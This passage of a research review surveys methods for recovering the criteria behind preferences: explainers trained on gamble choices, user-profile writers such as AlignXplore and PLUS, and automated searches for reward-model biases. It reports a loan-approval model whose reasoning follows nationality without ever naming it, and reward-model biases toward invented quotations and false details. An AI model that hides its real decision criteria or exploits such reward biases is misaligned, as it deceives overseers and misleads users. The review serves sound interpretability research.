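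Zhu and colleagues tested the first step by swapping reasoning between models. They removed the final percentages from the trained model's explanations and gave the rest to the untrained Qwen, which then made its own predictions. Its mean squared error fell from 0.0694 to 0.0212, most of the way to the trained model's 0.0148. When the trained model had to continue from the untrained model's reasoning, its error rose to 0.0695. Explanations from the two fine-tuned models, which had never been trained to reason, didn't help the untrained Qwen.

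This is close to the test missing from Rubric-ARM, because the untrained model had no chance to learn private meanings for the words. But the untrained model may have copied a conclusion instead of following an argument. Zhu and colleagues classify some of the reasoning steps as "producing a final prediction", and removing the percentages at the end would not remove a sentence like "most people will therefore choose B".

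An explanation can also determine a decision without naming the criterion behind it. *Do models say what they learn?*, an informal write-up of preliminary research, describes an experiment in which the same Qwen model, given the same kind of training, was rewarded for approving loan applications from Canadians and rejecting those from Americans. After training, about 99.5% of its decisions on new applications followed nationality, but it never gave nationality as a reason. When a Canadian's expenses exceeded income by $1,090, it called the shortfall a minor concern, but it treated the same shortfall as a serious risk for an otherwise identical American.

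The researchers then changed the nationality in the application while keeping the written reasoning fixed, and about 85% of the decisions stayed the same. So the reasoning determined most of the decisions, as it seems to in the gambling study, but it left out the rule that had shaped it. An explainer for gambles could similarly call a 10% chance of a prize "tempting" in one problem and "remote" in another, following a pattern it never states.

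Chat models may be especially unlikely to cite nationality, and the loan model was more likely to cite an applicant's net income when that was the criterion. Attitudes to money aren't taboo in the same way. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also objects to calling every omission unfaithful, since a short explanation can't include every factor and may still let a reader reproduce the prediction. But if the goal is to recover the criterion, a description that omits the only one has failed, even if it predicts well and the omission isn't called unfaithful.

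### Do the reasons match people's reasons?

The second step is harder, and Hoffman's warning that prediction doesn't reveal the mental process applies here. One difficulty is that the explainer predicts the behaviour of a crowd. If 65% choose option B, perhaps 65% compared expected values and the other 35% wanted the sure $27, or perhaps everyone was torn and leaned slightly towards B. The reward is the same in both cases. *To each their own theory* suggests that rival theories of risky choice may partly describe different strategies that a person can use. If so, there may be no single explanation for the whole crowd.

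Some of the choices in *choices13k* may have been made for no reason. Thomas and colleagues found that models trained on either *choices13k* or laboratory choices did worse on the other. When one gamble was clearly better, the online participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, split more evenly than the laboratory participants. Thomas and colleagues suspected guessing and careless choices. When the researchers added a simple model of this noise to a neural network trained on laboratory choices, its error on *choices13k* fell from 0.0277 to 0.0153.

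Suppose 95% of attentive people would pick the better gamble in a problem, but a fifth of the participants click at random. The share choosing the better gamble is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 86%. An explainer may attribute the other 14% to some aversion or bias, even though most of those people clicked at random. GPT-4.1 found well over a hundred different ideas in the explanations, but its list has no entry for inattention or random guessing. It had been told to name standard psychological effects, so it might have missed explanations that mentioned either one.

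Zhu and colleagues showed explanations to twenty volunteers, mostly graduate students and researchers, who had not made the choices being explained. For each of ten problems, each volunteer saw one explanation from the untrained model and one from the trained model, both without the final prediction. They picked the trained model's explanation as more reasonable 61.5% of the time, with a standard error of 5.2 points. This is probably a real but modest preference, and Zhu and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. It measures whether an explanation sounds sensible to readers who know something about the subject, so explanations that cite familiar theories would do well even if the theories were wrong for that problem.

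Asking the original participants would have been better but still inconclusive. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites work by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson showing that people often give plausible but inaccurate explanations of their own decisions.

Gambles allow a cleaner check because an experimenter can edit them exactly. RewardExplainer's rewrites could accidentally change an answer's length or polish, whereas changing a payout changes only that number. Suppose the explanation is that people choose option B for its higher expected value. The experimenter can replace B with a gamble that has a 95% chance of paying $25 and a 5% chance of paying $159, which keeps the expected value at $31.70. If far fewer people then choose B, expected value can't be the whole reason. Zhu and colleagues don't report any such test on new human choices, though it would require only a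 few hundred participants and a list of edited gambles.

### Reasons the explainer already knows

The method also depends on what the explainer knew beforehand. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the training with a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, reinforcement learning left an error of 0.0526, compared with 0.0162 for supervised fine-tuning. So Gemma could learn to predict the choices, but not through its own reasoning, which rarely included a calculation of expected value.

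Zhu and colleagues think this supports the hypothesis that reinforcement learning mostly brings out ideas a model already has. The loan researchers make the related point that training can hardly reinforce a reason the model never writes down. If that is right, an explainer can choose among known theories of risky choice and combine them, but is unlikely to find a new one. Zhu and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning on people's choices would lead a language model to prospect theory if it had been trained only on text from before Kahneman and Tversky's work.

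## Describing one person's preferences from a few choices

The gambling study predicted what a crowd would do, but a chatbot that adapts to its user needs a description of one person, and it may have only three or four of that person's choices. Those are far too few to train an explainer, so researchers train a single explainer on thousands of users and reward it for learning to interpret a short record of choices. It can then write a profile of a new user from their few choices without further training.

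An early version of the idea, *RLPF* (2024), trained a model to summarise users' past activities and rewarded it when Gemini 1.0 Pro could make good predictions from the summaries. Two systems from 2025, AlignXplore and PLUS, apply the same idea to choices between chatbot answers.

### Two profiles that fit the same five choices

Suppose a user asks five questions, such as why bread rises and what a mortgage is. Each time, the user picks an answer of about 40 words in everyday language over one of about 150 words full of technical terms. The profiles "prefers short answers" and "prefers everyday language" fit these choices equally well.

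The sixth question is how vaccines work. One answer takes 150 words and uses everyday language, while the other takes 40 words and mentions antigens and memory B cells. The user picks the longer one.

If the grader gives a probability of 0.9 to whichever answer the profile favours, both profiles give the first five choices a combined probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Those choices are therefore not evidence for one profile over the other. The sixth choice has a probability of 0.1 under the first profile and 0.9 under the second. If the two profiles were equally plausible before, the second is now nine times as likely as the first.

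In *Whose Boat does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues address the same difficulty by having a language model infer what kind of person might prefer each answer, including the rejected one.

### AlignXplore: a fixed grader

AlignXplore reads four past choices, each made up of a user's post, the reply the user preferred and a reply the user liked less. It reasons at length and then writes a profile of the user's likes and dislikes, such as a liking for formality. A fixed grader, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reads the profile and judges two replies to a new post. The reward is 1 if the grader gives the higher probability to the reply the user preferred, and 0 if it doesn't or if AlignXplore's output has the wrong format. In the vaccine example, "prefers everyday language" would get 1 and "prefers short answers" would get 0.

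The explainer has seven billion parameters. It was first trained to imitate 3,980 examples from a stronger model, all with profiles that had led to correct predictions, and then trained by reinforcement learning on 7,000 more examples.

The main test uses AlignX, a dataset based on forum discussions that comes with a description of each user's preferences along 90 dimensions. The table gives the share of new choices that each of three graders predicted correctly. Training used only the first grader.

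| What the grader received | Qwen2.5-7B | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four past choices, no profile | 50.3 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| Profile by the explainer before training | 57.6 | 58.7 | 59.6 |
| Profile by AlignXplore | 65.3 | 68.5 | 67.6 |
| Profile by DeepSeek-R1 | 70.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |
| AlignX's own description of the user | 64.6 | 74.3 | 79.0 |

AlignXplore's score fell from 65.3% to 61.8% without reinforcement learning. Its profiles also work with graders that weren't used in training, so the explainer can't have relied only on quirks of the training grader. But DeepSeek-R1, which is nearly a hundred times larger, wrote better profiles with no special training.

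With the first grader, AlignXplore's profiles did slightly better than AlignX's own descriptions, but results with the other graders show that the explainer had missed something. DeepSeek-R1 predicted 79.0% of choices from AlignX's descriptions, 11 points more than from AlignXplore's profiles. The first grader was small and apparently couldn't make full use of an accurate description, so its score was a poor guide to how much the explainer had missed.

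The gain also depends on the measure. AlignXplore's developers also checked whether a profile raises a chatbot's probability of writing the preferred reply more than its probability of writing the rejected one. The result on AlignX was 49.3%, no better than guessing, and even AlignX's own descriptions reached only 53.0%. The developers note that fluency and length distort this measure. *POPI* (2025), a similar system, was also tested on AlignX. Its trained summaries gave significant gains where the information about users was richest, but none from preference pairs or users' posts alone.

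*Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor, AlignXplore+, that extends the approach to book shopping and news reading. It replaces the all-or-nothing reward with the probability that the grader gives to the user's actual choice. The explainer averaged 75.1% over nine benchmarks, 4.2 points more than the larger GPT-OSS-20B. Its profiles also raised other models' scores by 0.76 to 8.7 points, depending on the model and task.

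### PLUS: a grader that trains alongside

Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train the grader as well. In their system, PLUS, the explainer turns two to four past choices into a profile of under 50 words, or under 100 for real users. The grader is a reward model that reads the profile before it scores an answer, so the same answer can get different scores for different users. The explainer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the grader gives to the user's choice, which is the usual reward-model penalty with its sign reversed. In the vaccine example, the better profile would get a reward of ln 0.9, or −0.11, and the worse one ln 0.1, or −2.30. Training alternates between the two models, and the grader learns to predict choices from the explainer's latest profiles. As with Rubric-ARM,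 words could take on meanings that only the two models share.

PLUS doesn't need explicit choices. When Nam and colleagues gave the explainer only the answers that users had preferred, as if they were ordinary past conversations, accuracy on their simulated users fell by at most about one point.

### Simulated users

Nam and colleagues first tested PLUS on simulated users, whose individual preferences were known because they were planted in the datasets. In the Pets dataset, half the users prefer to talk about dogs and half about cats. In UltraFeedback-P2, users value either helpfulness or honesty, and in UltraFeedback-P4 they value some of four qualities. Nam and colleagues dropped the UltraFeedback comparisons on which all users agreed. The figures are the accuracy of the smallest grader on held-out data.

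| What the grader received | Pets | P2 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 44.2 | 58.1 | 53.5 |
| Past choices in full | 100 | 59.6 | 57.2 |
| Profile by an untrained explainer | 96.2 | 59.9 | 56.9 |
| Profile by PLUS | 99.8 | 69.4 | 62.1 |
| The true preference | 100 | 69.1 | 70.6 |

On P2, PLUS did as well as a grader given the user's true preference. On P4, where a user's preference can combine qualities, it closed only about half the gap between a grader given no information about the preference and one given the true preference.

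On Pets, training corrected mistakes in the explainer's profiles. Before training, one profile described a user who "prefers short, factual information", which was a side effect of the facts the user had picked. After training, a profile described an interest in "cat behavior and properties", excluding dogs. The trained explainer also reached 93.7% accuracy for users who preferred birds or rabbits, which had never come up in training, compared with 72.5% for a grader that read the past choices in full.

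Both the explainer and the grader needed training. With an untrained explainer, a trained grader reached 59.9% on P2, and GPT-4o's profiles did no better. With a trained explainer and an untrained grader, accuracy was between 42% and 53%. A fixed grader can still work if it can already judge answers from a description, as AlignXplore's could.

With simulated users, Nam and colleagues could also have counted how many P2 profiles named the right quality, helpfulness or honesty, which is a stricter check than accuracy. They report only how well the grader predicted. If the profiles rarely named the right quality, the grader's 69.4% accuracy would suggest private meanings.

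### Real users

Real users were much harder. The PRISM dataset contains conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and about 20 chatbots. Nam and colleagues trained models on conversations from 1,000 of these people, then tested them on new conversations from the same people and on conversations from 308 people who were not in the training data.

| What the grader received | Known users | New users |
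|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 59.8 | 62.9 |
| Past choices in full | 60.1 | 60.6 |
| Profile by an untrained explainer | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| Profile by PLUS | 62.9 | 59.7 |
| The user's own survey ratings | 62.6 | 62.3 |

For known users, PLUS scored about three points higher than a grader that treated everyone alike. The test set has about 1,000 comparisons, so each figure has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, and the true gain may be smaller. Another method that ignores individual differences reached 61.8%.

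For new users, PLUS did worse than the grader that was given no information about them. Nam and colleagues attribute this to a dataset too small for the variety of its users, and suggest that the non-personalized models do well by predicting what the majority prefers. That explanation is plausible, but the explainer was trained specifically to write profiles of new users from a few choices.

The profiles looked more useful when other models read them. GPT-4o predicted new users' choices correctly 65.9% of the time without a profile and 72.1% with one. On controversial topics with known users, its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 73.0%. GPT-4o never trained with the explainer, so these gains can't come from private meanings developed in training. The newer GPT-4.1 gained only about three points on known users and scored 74.4% on new users with or without a profile.

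The profiles may have improved GPT-4o's predictions without capturing anything specific to each user, though. One PLUS profile describes a user who prefers "detailed, balanced responses avoiding definitive statements when there's uncertainty". Many people would share that preference, especially on controversial topics, and the same sentence might have improved GPT-4o's predictions for any of them. Nam and colleagues could check this by giving GPT-4o a different user's profile. If accuracy rose just as much, the profiles would be helping by describing what people generally like.

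They also had GPT-4o answer two questions for each new user, with and without the profile. The personalised answers won 72% of the comparisons, but the judge was a reward model working from users' survey ratings. That model predicts new users' real choices only 62.3% of the time, so the 72% win rate is weak evidence that the users themselves would have preferred the personalised answers.

### Falling back on common tastes

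Several papers report that language models write generic profiles of users. *PREDICT*, by Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, notes that the preferences models infer are often "broad and generic". The benchmark *CUPID* (2025) has a category for "shallow inference", in which a model relies on the current request or common sense and ignores the user's earlier conversations. In *RLPF*, summaries from the untrained model sometimes mentioned popular films, such as *The Godfather*, that weren't in the user's history.

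Training on predictions can make this worse. Suppose that 70% of people who make the same five ambiguous choices as this user want short answers, and 30% want everyday language. The explainer can't tell the two groups apart. On pairs like the vaccine one, always writing "prefers short answers" earns AlignXplore's reward 70% of the time, while a cautious profile that leaves the grader exactly undecided earns nothing. The explainer therefore learns to give all of these users the majority's profile, which is wrong for 30% of them.

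PLUS's reward penalises confident mistakes more heavily. If the grader is 90% confident in whatever the profile favours, the average rewards are

$$\text{majority profile: } 0.7\ln 0.9 + 0.3\ln 0.1 \approx -0.76 \qquad \text{cautious profile: } \ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$$

so caution comes out slightly ahead. With the plain probability that AlignXplore+ uses, the majority profile wins again, by 0.66 to 0.50.

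A good test for this habit is to reverse the preferences. AlignXplore's developers swapped the preferred and rejected replies in both the four past choices and the new one, which should hurt an explainer that always describes the common taste. Scores for profiles by the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 56.3% to 47.3%, while scores for AlignXplore's profiles fell only from 65.3% to 62.1%. Scores for AlignX's own descriptions, reversed in the same way, fell almost as much as AlignXplore's, so most of AlignXplore's small drop probably comes from the grader's tastes. On this dataset, at least, AlignXplore was responding to each person's choices.

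The order of training matters too. When AlignXplore's developers skipped the imitation stage, the profiles concentrated on generic qualities such as helpfulness. Liu and colleagues found that summaries written directly from a user's history tend to be too generic or focused too heavily on one aspect. For their imitation data, they instead had a language model write several narrow profiles, each meant to help predict one later choice whose outcome the model couldn't see. They threw out the profiles that led to wrong predictions and merged the rest.

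### Preferences that change

If the user who picked the five plain answers now picks a technical one, their taste may have changed, they may want more detail on this subject, or they may have clicked carelessly. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) calls single examples "partial, ambiguous, and noisy", and lists changes in preferences over time among the unsolved problems. PLUS assumes that a person's preferences stay the same across conversations.

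AlignXplore+ can revise a profile by reading the old one together with the user's latest choices. This saves rereading the whole history, but a detail that an early profile leaves out may be lost for good. Liu and colleagues therefore give an early profile P a reward that includes the success of later revisions:

$$R(P) = r(P) + \gamma \cdot \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

Here r(P) is the profile's own success in prediction, the R<sub>j</sub> are the rewards of G revised profiles, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the revisions count.

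The explainer writes several early profiles but revises only one of them, picked at random, and the formula as written adds the same bonus to all of them. If the algorithm compares the early profiles only with one another, the bonus cancels out and can't favour the one that was easiest to revise. Revising every early profile would fix this but would take more computation.

Preferences that depend on the situation need a different approach. For example, a user may want brief answers about cooking and long ones about tax. *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps one general profile for each user and has a frozen model rewrite it for each type of task. The rewriting instructions, also plain text, improve over several rounds on a small set of examples.

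### Would users recognise themselves?

A user can read a written profile and object to it, which isn't possible with a reward model. Liu and colleagues cite this as an advantage of written profiles over strings of numbers, and Nam and colleagues suggest letting users edit theirs. Neither group reports showing a profile to the person it describes. Nam and colleagues do compare some profiles with the survey in which PRISM's participants rated eight qualities from 0 to 100, but the survey is a coarse measure. For example, one participant rated six of the eight qualities at 100.

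Asking users whether their profile is accurate wouldn't be a good test either, because most people would accept a description like "values clear and balanced answers". A better test would be to show each user their own profile and a stranger's, and ask which is theirs.

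## Searching for criteria without training an explainer

DeepSeek-R1 had no special training in describing people, yet it wrote better user profiles than AlignXplore did. A language model can evidently suggest good criteria without such training, and researchers can use the judge's verdicts to pick out the good ones without changing the model's weights. Training an explainer is worthwhile only if it produces better criteria than this search does.

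Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, built a search of this kind for reward models. It looks for faults rather than a full description of what the model prefers. A fault is a feature that raises the reward model's score but that people would not like. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 stands in for people.

### The loop and the scoring

Wang and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 20 topics, such as workplace emails and requests to confirm a conspiracy theory, and had language models write questions on each. The search runs separately for each topic.

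1. Six open language models, with between one and 72 billion parameters, answer the questions, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads several scored answers to the same question and lists features that seem to go with the reward model's preference. After merging similar ones, the search starts from about 64 candidates.
3. An editing model adds each feature to a sample of answers. The reward model scores the versions with and without it, and Claude picks the better version.
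4. The search keeps the 16 most promising features, has a language model write four variations of each, and returns to step 3.

The scores in step 2 are inverted, so features that the reward model scores highly look like signs of bad answers. This steers the language model towards features that a reader might dislike. Its instructions don't mention reward models, because it might otherwise repeat reward-model biases described in its training data.

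Two numbers describe each feature A:

$$R(A) = \text{average of } \big[r(y_{\text{with}}) - r(y_{\text{without}})\big], \qquad J(A) = \text{share of pairs where Claude prefers } y_{\text{with}}$$

Ties count as half. A feature is a bias if R(A) is above zero and J(A) is below 0.5. Suppose the feature is an invented quotation from a sleep doctor, and adding it to four answers changes their scores by +0.9, +0.4, −0.1 and +0.4. R(A) is then 0.4. If Claude prefers the edited version of only one answer, J(A) is 0.25, so the quotation counts as a bias.

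Averaging over many answers makes this closer to RATE than to RewardExplainer's test of single verdicts. But to save money, Wang and colleagues mostly compare the edited answer with the untouched original, so they lose RATE's protection against an editor that also tidies the answer while making the intended change.

Because the search requires Claude's disapproval, it also misses any criterion Claude approves of. For example, if the reward model scores correct answers highly and Claude approves of them, correctness never appears in the results. The results list only disagreements between the two models, so a reader can't reconstruct the reward model's main criteria from them.

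### What Skywork-V2-8B rewards

The target was Skywork-V2-8B, which led RewardBench v2 at the time. After the search, Wang and colleagues tested the remaining features on fresh questions with three editing models from different companies, then removed duplicates and harmless features by hand. This left 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics. They tested those again on unseen questions, and ten passed. A feature passed if edits by at least two of the three models clearly affected the reward and edits by at least two clearly affected Claude's choice.

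The table shows six of the 17. Each cell gives the results with GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast as editor, in that order.

| Topic and added feature | Change in reward | Claude prefers edited answer | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinions: triple spaces between words | +1.27 / +1.20 / +1.00 | 2% / 2% / 2% | Yes |
| Made-up events: an uncited quotation from an official | +1.29 / +1.24 / +1.10 | 18% / 14% / 8% | Yes |
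| The chatbot's consciousness: a claim to learn continuously | +0.84 / +0.95 / +0.57 | 12% / 11% / 12% | Yes |
| Conspiracy theories: advice to see a mental health professional | +2.80 / +3.20 / +2.46 | 21% / 26% / 17% | Yes |
| Unethical acts: mistakes that lead to discovery | +1.87 / +1.57 / +0.12 | 23% / 57% / 21% | Yes |
| Ideas for TikTok: long bullet points | +6.37 / +0.27 / +0.99 | 33% / 18% / 27% | No |

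One of the sampled answers contained a typing error, so the language model proposed "minor spelling or typographical errors" as a feature. The reward model penalized such errors, with an R(A) of −0.40, but Claude penalized them so heavily that the feature survived the first selection. The reward model penalized the next variation, repeated words, even more. The variation after that, extra spacing between words, had an R(A) of +0.91. The last was triple spaces, which surprised Wang and colleagues most.

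The effect of triple spaces on the reward model's score depends on the topic. They raised the average score by 2.37 on questions about conspiracy theories and lowered it by 3.68 on requests for workplace emails. Similarly, adding a list had practically no effect across a broad mixture of questions but raised the score by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides. A single rubric for the whole reward model would have to leave out such preferences or state the topics where they apply.

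The quotations come from questions about events that never happened. When asked whether a newspaper had corrected a poll, one chatbot replied that it couldn't provide information about specific articles. The edited reply added a denial from an invented editor called Jane Doe. Wang and colleagues then tested a broader feature that they wrote themselves, the presence of specific but false details about the event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52, but Claude preferred the edited answer only 16% of the time. They speculate that rewarding such details could help explain why training on human feedback makes chatbots more convincing without making them more accurate, but they didn't train a chatbot to test this.

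Some of the other biases may reflect the same preference. Many of the original answers in their examples are bare refusals, such as "I can't help with that." The editor is supposed to keep the length about the same, which is impossible when it adds a sentence to a five-word answer. If the reward model gives low scores to curt refusals, adding either advice about mental health or a list of common mistakes would raise the score. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length would test whether the score rises anyway. This explanation doesn't apply to the triple spaces, because that edit leaves the words unchanged.

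The TikTok result shows how much an effect can depend on the editor. Long bullet points raised the reward by 6.37 points when GPT-5-mini wrote them, but by less than one point when either of the other two editors did. The search had used only GPT-5-mini until the final checks, and GPT-5-mini's edits gave the largest gain in reward for 12 of the 17 candidates, compared with about six expected by chance. A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidates will also keep those whose effects its editor exaggerates. Testing with the other editors exposed this problem here, but RewardExplainer's final test used only GPT-5-mini and so lacked this check.

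### Refining a few ideas or testing many

Best-of-N is a simpler search that writes many candidates at once, tests them all and keeps the best. Wang and colleagues compared it with their loop, holding the number of features tested at 320. They ran the loop for five rounds with four variations per survivor and for three rounds with eight, and ran best-of-N for a single round. They then compared the strength of the biases each version found, with a penalty for near-duplicates.

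The five-round search did best, followed by three rounds and then one. Wang and colleagues ran each version only once, and just six topics produced any biases that passed the checks, so they call for more runs before drawing firm conclusions. The longer searches also retest the remaining features on new questions each round, which removes features that had scored well by luck. Part of their advantage may come from this retesting rather than from better ideas. But refinement clearly mattered for the triple spaces, since the original feature they were developed from had nothing to do with spacing.

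### The planted biases

Wang and colleagues also planted biases to see what the search would miss. They chose three features that a simple text-matching rule can detect: an opening word such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headings, and bulleted or numbered lists. They then made two versions of an ordinary reward model,

$$r_{\pm}(y) = r(y) \pm b\,A(y) + \text{noise}$$

where A(y) is 1 if the answer has the planted feature and 0 otherwise. The version with the bonus b played the target reward model, and the version with the equal penalty took Claude's place. The random noise, with its size set by a number a, stood for everything else that might affect a score.

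They ran only the proposal step on these scores and checked whether the language model's list included the planted feature. In one experiment, they planted the opening word, kept the bonus fixed and increased the noise. The language model could still propose a relevant feature when the noise was far larger than the bonus. In another, they paired different features with different topics, so the planted feature was rare in some sets of answers and common in others. The proposal step succeeded more often when many answers had the feature and many lacked it than when nearly all or nearly none had it.

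Wang and colleagues plot these success rates but don't give the exact numbers. Each point is based on ten trials, so eight successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 49% to 94%.

Success in heavy noise is also weak evidence that the language model can infer a preference from scores. If the scores contain almost no information about opening words, the model must be proposing them because it notices them in the answers. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that this step also proposes features that do not separate high scores from low ones. That is harmless in a search that tests its proposals later. Openings, headings and lists are also among the first features anybody would suggest, so a bonus for something less obvious, such as mentioning a river, would have been a harder test.

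The experiment stops before any editing, selection or refinement, so it doesn't show how often the complete search would report a planted bias. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, ran their whole method on planted rules. Wang and colleagues infer that their search probably missed no obvious and pervasive bias of Skywork-V2-8B. The proposal step gives some support for this when a feature is common but not universal in the sampled answers. A rare feature has to turn up by accident or through variation, as the triple spaces did.

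### Turning recorded choices into principles

Wang and colleagues can score as many edited answers as their budget allows because their judge is a model. People's past choices are fixed, so a search for criteria that explain them has to test each candidate against the recorded pairs. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) did this in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, before most of the trained explainers existed. In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, the constitution. Findeis and colleagues reverse the process and look for the short constitution that agrees most with existing choices.

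A language model receives one pair of answers at a time, along with the judge's choice, and proposes principles that would explain that choice. The method groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A grader then applies each principle to every pair and either votes for an answer or marks the principle as irrelevant. The method discards principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones.

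This ranking favours principles that apply to many pairs over those that match the choice more reliably. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations that Nam and colleagues also used, a preference for overly long answers applied to 96.9% of pairs and matched the choice in 57.7% of those. A preference for numbered lists applied to only 17.7% of pairs but matched the choice in 71.6% of those. Per thousand pairs, length has a net score of about 149 and numbered lists about 76, so length ranks higher.

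Findeis and colleagues also planted criteria. One set of 30 pairs favoured cats over dogs, green over blue and lemon ice cream over raspberry, and the constitutions often came close to the planted rules. A more demanding test used human choices from AlpacaEval with every label reversed. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution, and with 66% on new pairs when given a constitution derived from 65 pairs. Because GPT-4o mostly disagrees with the reversed labels by default, the gain has to come from the constitution's principles. With the original labels, GPT-4o did about as well without a constitution as with one. The same could be true of ARGO, which lacks this baseline.

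GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed choices with the same constitutions, so the low agreement there was due to the grader. Testing the principles before choosing them mattered more than any other step. Without this testing, performance fell on every dataset that Findeis and colleagues tried, and the grader did no better than chance on the reversed choices.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses a similar procedure for generated images. A vision-language model writes five candidate rubrics for each labelled pair. A checking step then judges the pair by each rubric. If the verdict doesn't match the label, the model revises the rubric, or discards it after several failures. A language model merges the remaining rubrics into one. Passing the check proves little, because the model knew which image had won when it wrote the rubric. The benchmark results are more informative, because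 they compare each grader with and without the rubric. On human choices between images from HPDv3, the rubric raised GPT-5's accuracy from 72.4% to 76.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 76.6% to 78.3%, without updating either model's weights.

### Finding features before naming them

A language model that proposes criteria may overlook something that doesn't occur to it. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, therefore find the features first and describe them afterwards. They begin with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of a text, and take the difference between the embeddings of the two answers in each pair. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns a dictionary of features and rebuilds each difference from just a few of them. Using only a few at a time tends to make each feature easier to interpret. According to a summary of *What's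 In My Human Feedback?*, logistic regression then measures how much each feature affects the recorded choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2 + \dots + \beta_k z_k\big)$$

Here z measures how far the two answers differ on a feature and β is the feature's weight. This is close to Hoffman's policy capturing, except that the cues come from the autoencoder rather than a printed profile.

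The method distinguishes what a dataset can measure from what its labellers prefer. If the two answers in a pair never differ in humour, the labellers' choices can't show whether they like jokes. None of the trained explainers comes with this information about its data, although it would show which criteria a rubric could not have included. Few features seem to matter. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which uses the same kind of method, finds that five to ten concepts account for much of the preference signal across six datasets.

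One feature showed that users of LMArena, the later name of Chatbot Arena, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples and report a 37% gain in safety with no loss in general performance. The gain supports the feature's description indirectly, as RewardExplainer's repairs did.

Still, only the weights come from the choices. A feature's label is an interpretation of the texts that activate it, and a feature called "refuses" might also respond to short answers or an apologetic tone. The embedding also limits which features the autoencoder can find. It may contain little information about spacing, for example, and then the autoencoder could never find Skywork's triple spaces.

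### Fitting weights to named dimensions

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) start with the words and look for matching directions in the embeddings. They point out that a student who chose Brown University over Penn State probably liked its small classes, not its earlier place in the alphabet. If both differences appear in its features, a standard preference model treats them as equally plausible causes, but a language model asked for reasons will mention the classes.

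The method first samples pairs of options from a domain, such as films, and has a language model give reasons for choosing each option. This step doesn't require data on anyone's choices. The model then condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as "emotional depth", and compares options on each one. A Bradley-Terry fit turns those comparisons into scores. Finally, a regression finds the direction in the embeddings that best predicts the scores.

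A person's choices then determine the weights θ on these dimensions. Let u be the difference between the two options in a choice, measured on every dimension, and let s be 1 if the person picked the first option and −1 otherwise. The method minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \sigma\big(s_t\,u_t^{\top}\theta\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the usual reward-model penalty for poor predictions, and the second keeps the weights small. The third pulls the weights towards θ̄, which comes from the person's corrections. After each choice, the person sees a few provisional conclusions in plain words and can keep, remove or change them.

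Suppose someone picks a film that scores 0.8 higher than its rival on both emotional depth and slowness. The choice alone gives both dimensions the same weight, so we can't tell from it which one the person liked. If the person keeps "likes emotional films" and removes "likes slow films" with one click, θ̄ is positive for emotional depth and zero for slowness, and the fit gives emotional depth more weight.

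Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films. The model predicted new choices better when confined to the named dimensions than when confined to random directions. People's corrections could improve the predictions further, and people preferred the resulting profiles in direct comparisons. But people can sincerely approve of a flattering account of themselves, so their endorsement doesn't establish that a profile has recovered the criteria they actually use.

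The dimensions captured between 14% and 17% of the variation in how the options' embeddings differ on moral dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% on chatbot answers. This leaves more variation between chatbot answers in which unnamed features could affect people's choices. Much of that variation may have no effect on anyone's choice, however, so the 6% figure doesn't mean that 94% of the preference is missing.

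### What does training add?

Wang and colleagues spent the most on Claude's judgements, and this expense limited them to a single family of reward models. Their method also needs a new search for each topic or reward model. A trained explainer has most of its costs up front and can then describe a new pair by generating a few lines, though He and colleagues still had to edit and rescore answers to check what their explainer suggested.

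That advantage depends on using the explainer again. AlignXplore and PLUS have to keep describing new users, and a separate search for each user would be slow and would have only a handful of choices to test descriptions against. ARGO's explainer is no longer needed once it has produced a good rubric for the domain. Training is hardest to justify in that case, because a search could produce the same kind of rubric.

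The untrained methods also tend to be easier to check. Wang and colleagues report each bias's effect on the reward, and Findeis and colleagues report each principle's count of right and wrong votes. ARGO's final rubrics read well, but they come with one accuracy figure for the whole text, so a reader can't tell which lines contribute to it.

Whether a method can find unexpected criteria depends less on training than on where its candidate criteria come from. *From Weights to Words* is the most restricted, because its dimensions start as sensible-sounding reasons from a language model, and nobody would give triple spacing as a reason. Reinforcement learning probably has a similar limit, as the gambling study suggested. Wang and colleagues' loop reaches less obvious criteria by varying features that have already produced odd results.

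None of these studies compares a trained explainer with an untrained search on equal compute. Jia and colleagues came closest, finding that their search for a better grading document soon stalled when they left the editing model untrained. This is evidence that training helps, but it comes from one document and one search method. It also doesn't show how well the untrained search could have done with a stronger model or with the compute used for training.

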